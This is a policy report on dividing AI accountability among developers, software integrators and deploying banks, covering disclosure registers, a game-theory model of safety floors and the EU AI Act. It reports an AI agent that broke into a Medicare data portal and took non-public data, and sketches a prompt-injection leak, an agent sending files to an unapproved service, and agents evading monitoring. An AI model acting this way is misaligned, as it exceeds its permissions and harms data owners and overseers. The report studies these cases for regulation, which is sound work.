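Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries by hand against their sources. Forty-five were correct in every field they checked, four had sources that the researchers couldn't check, and one described an established relationship as proposed. The map's entries therefore seem mostly faithful to the documents. But this check can't detect omissions, and 80.1% of the ties rest on a single document, which might be a press release that exaggerates a deal.

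Private contracts are the biggest gap, because a contract between a mid-sized bank and its software supplier will probably never appear in the news. The searches were also in English and gave the best coverage of companies close to the large developers, so India's regulators would find much less about Indian deployers than about American developers. The map links organisations, so even a complete one wouldn't show which model version a product uses or what the software firm changed.

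Still, the method is easy to adapt, since adding organisations to the search only requires changing the settings. The Reserve Bank of India could start with a list of lenders instead of developers, then use its supervisory powers to ask about contracts that do not appear in public documents.

### What developers publish about use

Developers could give regulators some of this information by publishing who uses their models and for what, but few do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual assessment by academic researchers, scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven developers prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information.

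Developers met an average of 25% of the indicators on usage data, such as how much people use the model, for which purposes and in which countries. They met an average of 29% of those on impact, which cover topics such as the main products built on the model, the largest business customers and the biggest government contracts. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI met none of the usage indicators, and no company gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

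A developer can get a point for information it lacks if it admits this and names the party that has it, so a high score doesn't always mean that the information is available. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored far above most other developers on usage, but both said they lacked important information from deployers about how much they use the models and for what. The accountability horizon therefore limits what even the developers most willing to publish can disclose.

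Model versions are another weak point. All 13 developers publish a log of changes to their models, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) don't disclose how they number and retire versions. Wan and colleagues warn that this can make it hard for firms further down the chain to be sure they are using the right version. If the software firm can't tell which version it has, the bank and its regulator can't either.

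The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Still, some of the fall is real. For example, OpenAI stopped naming the company that provides its computing power.

Some developers have shown that they can be more open. Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people do with its models. A regulator could use similar figures to estimate how common a sensitive use is, although consumer conversations are a poor guide to how banks use AI.

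### What the information is worth: an invented example

Finding out who uses AI for what costs money, so a regulator needs some idea of how much that information is worth. The following numbers are invented and in no particular currency.

There are 10,000 deployers. A safety review costs 50,000 per deployer. If the deployer uses AI for something sensitive, such as lending or diagnosis, the review prevents 400,000 of harm. Otherwise it prevents nothing. The regulator doesn't know what share of uses are sensitive, but thinks 5% and 30% are equally likely.

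Reviewing everyone costs 500 million. If 5% of uses are sensitive, the reviews prevent 200 million of harm, for a net loss of 300 million. If 30% are sensitive, they prevent 1,200 million, for a net gain of 700 million. The average of the two outcomes is a net gain of 200 million, so reviewing everyone is better on average than reviewing nobody.

If the regulator learns the share before it decides, it reviews nobody when the share is 5% and everyone when the share is 30%, which raises the average gain to 350 million. If it also learns which deployers have sensitive uses, it can review only those deployers and gain 350,000 from each review.

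| What the regulator knows | Gain if 5% are sensitive | Gain if 30% are sensitive | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither the share nor the deployers | −300 million | 700 million | 200 million |
| the share | 0 | 700 million | 350 million |
| which deployers are sensitive | 175 million | 1,050 million | 612.5 million |

These gains are before subtracting the cost of gathering the information. Knowing the share is worth up to 150 million, and knowing which deployers are sensitive is worth up to 412.5 million, or 41,250 per deployer.

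The regulator could estimate the share very cheaply. A random sample of 100 deployers would include about five sensitive uses in one case and about 30 in the other, which would almost certainly be enough to tell the two cases apart. Even a full review of all 100 would cost only 5 million. Identifying every sensitive deployer is harder and probably requires a register, but the register doesn't have to be complete. If a fifth of the sensitive deployers failed to sign up and the regulator reviewed only those that did, the average gain would still be 490 million.

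Information is valuable only if it could change a decision. Reviewing everyone is worthwhile whenever more than 12.5% of uses are sensitive. If the regulator were unsure whether the share was 20% or 30%, it would review everyone in either case, so learning the exact share would have no value.

The example gives some support to the Indian plan to learn about the chain before setting duties, but learning takes time. Suppose the harm and the reviews recur every year, and the regulator spends a year building a register and reviews no one in the meantime. It gives up the 200 million it could have expected from reviewing everyone that year. Targeted reviews would make up the loss in about six months, so the wait would be worthwhile. It would be much less clearly worthwhile if the register took five years, or if the harms included deaths that later savings couldn't make up for. The regulator could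 also review the most obviously sensitive deployers, such as hospitals, while it built the register.

### The Medicare breach

A regulator also needs to learn what has gone wrong soon enough to act on it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

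OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said none was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

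The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, in three stages:

- **54 days to notice.** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs.
- **29 days to tell anyone.** On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- **Nine days to pass it on.** The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it several days after that.

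According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Wanting a complete account is understandable, but the portal apparently remained vulnerable in the meantime, and anyone else could have found the same way in.

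Each delay needs a different remedy. Only better monitoring of the agent could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. A legal deadline for reporting, such as California's 15 days, typically starts when a company discovers an incident. It could have roughly halved the 29 days OpenAI then took to report the breach, if the breach had been serious enough for the deadline to apply. The last nine days of delay were the government's, and a staffed contact point for AI incidents, with instructions on whom to alert, would probably have prevented most of them.

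The breach also shows the limits of relying on contracts to pass on information. Services Australia wasn't using the agent and hadn't bought anything that contained it, so no supplier owed it a warning. Public records couldn't help either. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, dates the breach to June but could list it only after someone had made it public.

### Which disclosure supplies which fact

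No single kind of disclosure covers all six facts.

| Instrument | What it can tell a regulator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of deployers | who uses which product, and for what | entries go out of date, and some deployers won't sign up |
| Model documentation | the model's limits, test results and version history | the developer writes it without knowing every later use |
| Component list | which models, data and tools are inside a product | it doesn't show how the parts behave together |
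| Incident reports | what has gone wrong | they cover only what a company notices and counts as an incident |
| Confidential disclosure | customer lists, security details and other secrets | outsiders can't check it |

In the invented example, a register is the most valuable of these because it separates the sensitive deployers from the rest. Each entry could list only the deployer's name, the product, its supplier, its purpose and roughly how many people it affects. A bank could provide these details without knowing anything about the model.

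However, a regulator would need both the register and the component lists to deal with a faulty model. Suppose an AI company finds that one version of its model misreads irregular payslips. The component lists would show which products contain that version, and the register would show which banks use those products. With the register alone, the regulator would not know which banks were affected. The lists have to be current, which is difficult when a developer can update a rented model overnight. Software firms would need to generate the lists automatically, and developers would have to give every version a stable name.

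Model documentation is more useful to the software firm than to the regulator, because the firm can use it to decide whether the model suits loan applications and what to test before selling the assistant. Developers already produce some of this documentation under commercial pressure. The four developers in the transparency index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. Small software firms may lack the bargaining power to get this information, so a legal minimum would help them most.

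Incident reports are the only instrument here designed to reveal failures in use. They work best if the duty to report covers near misses and if people outside the chain can also report. Rejected applicants, for example, could complain to a banking regulator, which could look for patterns across banks that no bank would see in its own files.

### Secrets, security, cost and unread paperwork

Developers mostly object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Anthropic said it did not disclose information for 27 of the 100 indicators in the transparency index because that information is proprietary. Google argued that publishing the computing power behind a model, together with other details, could help competitors work out its approach and attackers reverse-engineer it.

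These arguments are stronger for information about how a company builds a model than for information about where people use it. A rival can't copy a model by learning that 8% of its business use is in lending. Google objected to some of the indicators on distribution and impact because they are difficult to measure, which is a reason to agree on a method rather than to publish nothing. A software firm's customer list is a commercial secret, however, so the regulator should receive it in confidence and the public should get totals by sector and country.

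Security is a more serious problem for component lists. An attacker who knew how to get past one model's safeguards could search a public list for every product built on that model. But companies can often describe their security in general terms without weakening it. Eight of the 13 developers in the index disclose how they protect their models' weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

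Giving the details only to a regulator reduces this risk but does not remove it. A government database of which banks run which models would attract attackers, and the Medicare portal was also a government system. Companies can reasonably ask how a regulator will protect their files before they submit them. The regulator could also collect less, for example by leaving the full component list with the software firm and demanding it only when a fault appears.

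A register should be kept short to limit its cost, but cost is a poor reason not to have one. If each of the 10,000 deployers in the invented example spent 1,000 on completing a short form, the total would be 10 million, a small fraction of the 412.5 million that the information could be worth. Detailed documentation costs far more, especially for a small software firm that has to produce it in a different format for each regulator.

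Software is also making public information easier to gather. Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent with their own team on six companies. On average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that took expertise to weed out. A regulator could use such tools to fill in parts of a form and ask the company only to correct those parts.

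Even disclosure that is easy to produce is wasted if nobody reads it. OpenAI's five-paragraph email about Medicare described a real vulnerability but went unread for a day and a half. A regulator that demanded a 50-page report from each of 10,000 deployers would have half a million pages to read and could easily miss a warning in one of the reports. It would do better to start with a one-page form that software can sort, and to add a question only when it can name a decision that the answer might change.

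## Who in the value chain can prevent which harms?

Even with a perfect map of the chain, a regulator would have to decide who must look for the fault in the loan assistant and who must fix it. The duty could go to whoever knows about the risk, controls its cause, can prevent it most cheaply, or profits from the system. The choice hardly matters when all four rules lead to the same company, but for some harms they lead to different companies, or to one that can't do much.

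### Knowledge, control, cost and profit

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software industry's trade association BSA, argues that each company's responsibilities should fit its role, which depends mainly on what the company knows and can do. A deployer, for example, knows how it uses the system, so it can arrange human oversight, review the outputs and handle complaints. BSA compares this approach with privacy law, which distinguishes companies that decide why and how to process personal data from companies that process it on their instructions.

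Making a bank responsible for testing training data it has never seen would be pointless. But BSA largely treats each company's current knowledge as fixed, although a company can often choose how much to find out. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) points out that the parties who could learn to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to do so. Reed and colleagues see the same problem among regulated firms, because a firm can plausibly claim ignorance if it barely monitors its system, whereas careful monitoring produces evidence against it. A rule based only on what companies know would therefore reward them for avoiding information about their systems.

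*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers a better version. This voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, assigns a task to any company that has enough information or capability to do something useful about a risk, or substantially more than others in the chain. It also covers companies with the *opportunity to develop* that capability, so a developer that could run a cheap test is still responsible if it doesn't.

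Under this guidance, developers do the testing that requires direct access to the model or its training data, guard against foreseeable misuse, and pass on what other companies need to know. Integrators and deployers assess the risks of their own use, ask for missing information, and report serious faults back to the developer. However, several companies may qualify for the same task, and each may assume another is doing it, so a regulator would have to name one of them as the lead.

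According to Reed and colleagues, the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible organisation has both knowledge and control at the same time. In an AI value chain, one company often has the knowledge and another the control. To solve this, Fraser and Suzor propose in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) treating a hazard as a set of conditions, including the system's features, the setting and the way organisations work, instead of looking for the cause of each bad output.

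Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, gives the example of companion chatbots that encouraged users to harm themselves. No one controls a chatbot's individual replies the way a car maker controls an airbag. But companies chose to market some of these products to people with mental illness, make them available to children and offer personas such as a "possessive girlfriend". They could foresee the danger of these choices and could change them. Similarly, the software firm in the loan example may not be able to predict which applicant the assistant will reject, but it can foresee that trimming long documents will sometimes remove something important.

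The control must also be usable in practice. The loan officer has formal authority to overrule the assistant, but may have only a few minutes per file and no way to see which page is missing. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) warns against "moral crumple zones", in which people take the blame for failures they lacked the knowledge or means to prevent. It argues that developers can often foresee malfunctions that surprise users.

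The cost rule comes from negligence law. Harvard JOLT Digest explains that American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A regulator can extend this formula by comparing the cost of prevention across the value chain.

In a hypothetical example, 40 banks use the assistant, and its fault costs rejected applicants an average of 20,000 a year at each bank, or 800,000 in total. A bank would have to spend 30,000 a year on tests to find the fault, which is more than the harm it would prevent, so under the formula no bank is negligent. But the software firm could run the tests for all 40 banks for 100,000, far less than the total harm. A regulator that considers each bank separately could therefore wrongly conclude that the harm is not worth preventing.

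*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects that the formula is too utilitarian. The objection has some merit here because the formula gives very little weight to a refused loan of 500, even if the applicant needed it to keep their home. A regulator that used the cost rule would have to count such harms as well as the money at stake.

The argument for the profit rule is mostly about fairness. A company that gains from a risky product should bear the burden of making it safe, and it probably has the money. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warned that small firms selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. The profit rule would often spare them that burden. But a company can profit from a system it can't improve. The cloud host earns money from every loan assessment but can't correct the bank's cut-off. Profit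 therefore seems a better guide to who should pay for prevention than to who should carry it out.

### Four harms in the loan chain

**Biased refusals.** The fault that leads the assistant to reject seasonal workers could lie in the model, in the software firm's changes or in the bank's cut-off, so no one can apply the control rule until the fault is found. The software firm is usually best placed to look first, because it can compare results across banks and test the finished product once for all of them. The bank should still check its own refusals, since only it can see the effect of its cut-off. If the model is at fault, the AI company has to correct it or warn its customers.

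**Leaked customer data.** An applicant might upload a document containing hidden text that tells the assistant to reveal other people's files. The AI company can train its model to ignore such instructions, but this won't always work. The software firm can prevent the leak by building the assistant so that it can open only the file it is working on. Berkeley's 2026 guidance on AI agents recommends this principle, called least privilege, for access to sensitive data, according to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026). The knowledge, control and cost rules all favour a duty on the software firm, with the bank responsible for deciding which files to connect.

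**A dangerous capability in the base model.** The model behind the assistant might also be able to write advanced malware. The bank will never ask it to and wouldn't know how to test for this ability. The AI company can test the model before release, and one set of safeguards protects people from misuse by any of its customers. It also earns money from the model's general abilities, so all four rules make it responsible. Barrett and colleagues extend the developer's duty to research systems it never plans to release. They add that fine-tuning can create abilities the base model lacked, so a software firm that substantially changes the model should take on some of the testing.

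**Misuse by a customer.** Suppose a predatory lender subscribes to the assistant to find people desperate enough to accept ruinous terms. The lender has the knowledge, the control and most of the profit, but a duty has little effect on someone who intends to ignore it, so someone else has to be able to notice the misuse. The AI company's filters probably wouldn't catch it, since the requests look like ordinary loan work. The software firm could check who its customers are and investigate a lender that keeps sorting applicants by financial distress. The cloud host could close the account once someone told it about the problem.

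A developer might argue that it isn't responsible for what a customer does on purpose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence for a jailbreak only when the jailbreak was sophisticated. That seems right, because otherwise a developer could avoid responsibility by having safeguards so weak that anyone could get past them.

| Harm | Who knows, or could find out | Who controls the cause | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who profits |
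|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased refusals | software firm, by comparing banks | AI company, software firm or bank | usually the software firm | all three |
| Leaked customer data | software firm and bank | software firm and bank | software firm | all three |
| Dangerous capability | AI company | AI company | AI company | mainly the AI company |
| Misuse by a lender | the lender, and the software firm if it checks | the lender, though suppliers can cut it off | software firm | the lender and its suppliers |

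The software firm appears in three of the four rows, although it may be the smallest company in the chain. There is a theoretical reason for governments to be careful about concluding from this that they should regulate integrators and deployers and leave developers alone, except where catastrophic risks are involved.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model with two companies. A "generalist" creates a general-purpose AI model, and a "domain specialist" adapts it for a particular use. They correspond to the developer and the integrator. The simplest version works like this:

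1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for the developer, the integrator or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make the model. Safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the cost is the square of that number, so twice as much safety costs four times as much.
4. The integrator chooses how much safety to add. Its cost is the square of the amount it adds.
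5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety, and the companies split it as agreed. If either had walked away, both would have got nothing.

If the developer brings safety to *b*₀, the integrator brings it to *b*₁, and the developer's share of the revenue is *s*, their profits are:

- developer: *s* × *b*₁ − *b*₀²
- integrator: (1 − *s*) × *b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

With an even split and no regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

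Now suppose the regulator requires the integrator to reach 0.4, a floor the product already exceeds, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer now knows that the integrator must reach 0.4 even if the developer contributes nothing. In that case, the integrator receives 0.2 in revenue and spends 0.16 on safety, which still leaves a small profit. The developer receives 0.2 and spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it made before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

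The table applies the same formulas to other floors, keeping the even split.

| Floor | Developer contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the integrator | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the integrator | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the integrator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

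A strict floor for the integrator alone does raise safety, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the integrator in business and takes all the profit. With suitable floors for both, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. A promise alone couldn't achieve this, because the integrator moves last and would do better by cutting back once the developer had invested. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

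If the two companies split revenue evenly, any floor for the integrator between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. If the developer received only a fifth of the revenue, the range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.5. This gives the profit rule some support, since leaving the developer out is riskier when it takes most of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful floor exists for every split that gives both companies a share. In their own example, the floor is 0.49 and the companies also renegotiate the split. The developer's share rises from half to about 88%, the integrator makes no profit, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

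Several assumptions matter here:

- **Safety sells.** Revenue rises with safety, so the developer has a reason to invest before any regulation. If customers didn't care about safety, there would be no investment to lose.
- **The integrator can do the developer's work.** In the model, a unit of safety is the same whoever adds it. A software firm might manage to correct misread payslips by adding its own checks, but it can't remove a dangerous capability from a model it rents.
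- **Everyone complies, and everyone knows it.** A developer that doubted whether the integrator would meet the floor would be taking a risk by cutting back.
- **Costs rise steeply.** The proof uses squared costs, though Laufer and colleagues expect it to work for higher powers too.

The theorem also covers only one integrator. In an example with three integrators, a safety floor for them lowered safety in two of their three markets. Laufer and colleagues then simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the companies also invested in performance. Safety fell when the floor was just below the level without regulation and applied mostly to the integrator.

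Nobody has tested the prediction on real companies. One country's weak standard for lenders probably wouldn't much change the safety spending of an AI company with thousands of customers. The effect would be more plausible if many regulators set weak standards in many sectors. They could easily do so by accident, because a cautious regulator might set the minimum slightly below current practice so that most firms could comply, and that is the level at which a minimum does harm in the model.

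### The case for regulating uses

Many scholars still think regulators should concentrate on how people use AI, and they have a good argument. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations around the technology, and that claims about a component's safety mean little without a context of use. If so, it is somewhat artificial to say that a developer adds 0.25 of safety before anyone knows what the product will be. Reed and colleagues similarly note that a developer can document known biases in its training data but probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Brown reports that Britain relied on sector regulators because it judged them best placed to understand the context.

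This argument works well for the bank's cut-off, which is relevant only to lending, but less well for misread payslips. That fault would affect every lender, landlord and benefits office using the model, and each of their regulators would have to find it separately. Although the harm occurs when the model is used, it may still be most efficient to correct the model itself.

Laufer and colleagues' result shows that weak rules for uses are risky if developers have no duties of their own, not that regulating uses is a mistake. A banking regulator could set a demanding standard for loan decisions, while a separate rule required developers to disclose known faults and either correct them or warn customers. Brown also recommends mandatory channels for passing information down the chain and complaints back up. Without them, a bank might know that the assistant was treating people unfairly but have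 no way to get the model fixed.

### When the developer can't take the model back

Open-weight models give companies further down the chain more control, which helps with two of the four harms. If the software firm downloads a model instead of renting one, the bank can run the assistant on its own computers, so applicants' files don't have to go to the AI company or a cloud host. The software firm can also do its own retraining if the model misreads payslips.

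Dangerous capabilities and deliberate misuse are harder to deal with once a developer has released a model's weights, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies, close a customer's account or recall a faulty version. Barrett and colleagues note that the developer effectively can't shut down the systems that others build with the weights, and that the same is true if someone leaks them.

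The four rules now conflict badly. The developer still knows the most about the model, but whoever runs a copy controls that copy. The developer may earn nothing from it, while a cloud host profits from renting out the computers that run it. A catastrophe is easiest to prevent before release, when the developer has complete control but doesn't yet know who will use the model or for what.

One answer is to make the developer's main duty apply when it decides whether to release the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend staged release or structured access, which let a developer learn from limited use before it gives up control. The developer could also test a version of the model with the refusals removed. However, testers have to find every serious problem in advance. If someone discovers a year later how to get dangerous help from the model, the developer can publish a warning but can't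 make anyone delete their copy.

Another answer is to give more duties to the companies that host or adapt open models. A cloud host can check who is renting large amounts of computing power, and an integrator can install its own filters. But a criminal with enough hardware doesn't need a host, and a small software firm may not know how to test for the dangers it has taken on. Brown suggests that policymakers pay attention to how developers release a model, because that determines who can do what afterwards.

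For an open model without dangerous capabilities, it seems reasonable to place most duties on the firms that adapt and use it, since they control it. For an open model that could help someone build a biological weapon, duties further down the chain are much too easy to avoid. Preventing harm then depends almost entirely on the decision to release the model, so its developer should have to meet a stricter test than a developer that can still correct its mistakes after release. Some laws instead give open models lighter duties.

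### When the system chooses the means

Suppose the bank replaces the assistant with an agent and tells it to clear a backlog of applications by Friday. Some applicants' payslips are missing, so the agent finds an online verification service and sends it their files. Nobody had told the agent to do this or thought to forbid it.

The bank set the goal and let the agent decide how to reach it. Reed and colleagues point out that the agent might also recruit other agents that can't be trusted. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this widens the existing gaps in what developers, integrators and deployers know. The AI company didn't know about the verification service, the software firm expected the agent to ask for help, and the bank expected it to do a clerk's work faster.

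Even a careful assessment can go out of date quickly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that an agent's risks change when its model is updated, it gets new tools or login credentials, or its environment changes. Many financial institutions struggle to say consistently which agents they are running, what those agents may do and which controls contain them. The guidance on model risk management that American banking regulators issued in April 2026 excluded generative and agentic AI.

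Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how it is described. According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), the injured person in a lawsuit will describe the risk in general terms, while the company will focus on the particular chain of events. Almost nobody could have predicted that a particular agent would send particular files to a particular service, but many people could have predicted that an agent with a deadline, access to private files and an internet connection might send information to the wrong place. Abungu argues that excusing a developer just because the exact path to the harm was new would misallocate responsibility.

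*Regulating AI Agents* describes a small experiment that illustrates the difference. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The business lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into steep discounts. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The fish order would have been hard to predict, but after the first trial anyone could have predicted that people would persuade the agent to give things away.

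Fraser and Suzor's approach fits agents well because it focuses on the conditions that people created. *Operational Agency* (2026) would also judge whether a developer took reasonable care by looking at its safeguards, human oversight and internal documents. However, any harm is foreseeable if it is described generally enough. If it were enough to foresee that "an agent might do something harmful", a company would be at fault however careful it had been. It is better to ask whether the company could have foreseen the kind of action the agent took, given its tools and permissions.

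A company also can't escape responsibility by pointing out that no person made the decision. After the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation is responsible for choosing to use such a system.

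Reed and colleagues discuss several ways to regulate agents, and each has a serious weakness.

A regulator could require banks to sign contracts that oblige their suppliers to share information and cooperate. Britain's financial regulator already does this for outsourced computing, and suppliers have responded by offering special terms to financial firms. But suppliers are likely to resist making promises about agents whose actions they can't predict.

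Regulators could also supervise the most important AI suppliers directly. Britain can do this for companies whose failure would threaten the financial system. Direct supervision would put duties on the companies with the most technical knowledge, but they may know far more than the officials supervising them. Many suppliers are also foreign, so their governments may object, and the suppliers could face conflicting demands from dozens of countries.

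Another possibility is to require an agent to do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Judges could then rely on evidence from experienced loan officers. The standard is easy to understand, and Britain has adopted something similar for self-driving cars. But agents fail differently from people. A careless loan officer might send out a few files, while an agent could repeat the mistake at every bank that uses it before anyone noticed.

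Finally, staff or regulators could watch agents while they work and suspend them if something goes wrong. Other AI systems would probably have to do much of the watching, because people can't read the logs quickly enough. An agent might learn to get around the monitoring, and its explanation of what it did may not be true. Companies would still have a reason not to monitor agents closely, unless failing to do so were itself a breach.

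Limiting what an agent can do is less ambitious and probably more reliable. Reed and colleagues argue that a company needs technical restrictions on an agent's scope as well as a policy of reviewing its decisions. If the loan agent can contact only approved services, the bank doesn't have to foresee every other service it might have found. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that leading developers and major platforms have independently adopted similar controls for agents, but that many problems remain unsolved when several agents work together or depend on outside suppliers. Restrictions also make agents less useful, so banks will be tempted to loosen them. A company should therefore have to reassess the risks before granting an agent a new permission, since it knows about the change and can still refuse it.

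## How do laws divide duties among developers, deployers and users?

The EU AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to put duties like these into law. A company's duties under the Act depend on its role and on what the AI system is for. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, law enforcement and judging creditworthiness. The loan assistant is therefore high-risk, while a chatbot that gives the bank's opening hours is not.

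### The loan assistant under the EU Act

The AI company is the provider of a general-purpose model, so it has to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data, and explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of the most powerful models also have the safety duties set out in the EU's code of practice.

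The software firm, as the provider, has the most duties. It must manage the assistant's risks throughout its life, check the quality of any data it trains on, keep records, make the system accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the assistant, the firm carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. For credit systems, the firm does this assessment itself, and no outside body checks the result.

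The bank's duties mostly concern how it uses the assistant. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the assistant is creating a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the assistant and tell the software firm and the regulator. A bank that assesses people's credit must also consider how the system could affect their fundamental rights before first using it. Most private deployers don't have to do this.

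Several of these duties require one company to pass information to another:

| From | To | What it must pass on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | software firm | documentation of the model's abilities and limits | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| AI company | software firm | information, technical access and help, under a written agreement | December 2027 |
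| software firm | bank | instructions, including the assistant's limits and how to oversee it | December 2027 |
| bank | software firm and regulator | warnings of risks and serious incidents | December 2027 |
| bank | applicant | notice that it uses the assistant, and an explanation on request | December 2027 |

On paper, this division of duties covers each possible reason the assistant might reject too many people with seasonal incomes. If the model misreads irregular payslips, the AI company should disclose that limit. If the software firm's trimming loses a page, the firm should find the problem in testing. If the bank's cut-off is too strict for a cautious model, the bank should notice when it monitors results.

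The deployer's duty to monitor the system is the least reliable of these duties. A deployer only has to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a bank might never compare refusal rates for seasonal and salaried workers if the software firm didn't suggest it. Banks can also fulfil the duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it works only if those rules cover faults like this one.

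### What applies in December 2026

Most of the rules in the table aren't in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

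The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating this as a broad pause, and some duties do apply:

- The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025. On 2 December 2026, the EU added bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.
- Providers and deployers have had to attend to their staff's understanding of AI since February 2025, but the Omnibus softened this duty. They now have to take measures to support it and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.
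- Model providers have had their main duties since August 2025.
- Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out. Providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December to mark their output as artificial.

So for now the AI company has substantial duties under the Act, while the software firm and the bank have few that concern the loan decision. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply to both.

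The postponement also makes an existing exemption more valuable. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start stays outside them until its design changes significantly. What matters is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A software firm that launched its assistant in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to new banks in 2030, and neither the firm nor those banks would have the high-risk duties. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.)

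This gives the firm a reason to leave a flawed product alone, since a redesign that fixed the payslip problem might trigger all the duties. But few AI products stay the same for three years. The AI company might retire the assistant's model and force the software firm to switch to a new one. The Commission should decide well before December 2027 whether swapping the model is a "significant change" in the assistant's design, because the answer could determine how many older products escape the duties.

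### How a bank becomes a provider

*How to Allocate Responsibility Along the AI Value Chain* notes that AI systems are rarely static. A law based on roles therefore needs a rule for when a change creates new duties. In the EU, that rule is Article 25 of the AI Act, which makes a bank the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations.

The simplest way for a deployer to take on a provider's duties is to put its own name on the product. If a bank rebrands a software firm's loan assistant as its own, it takes on those duties, although its contract with the firm can divide them differently.

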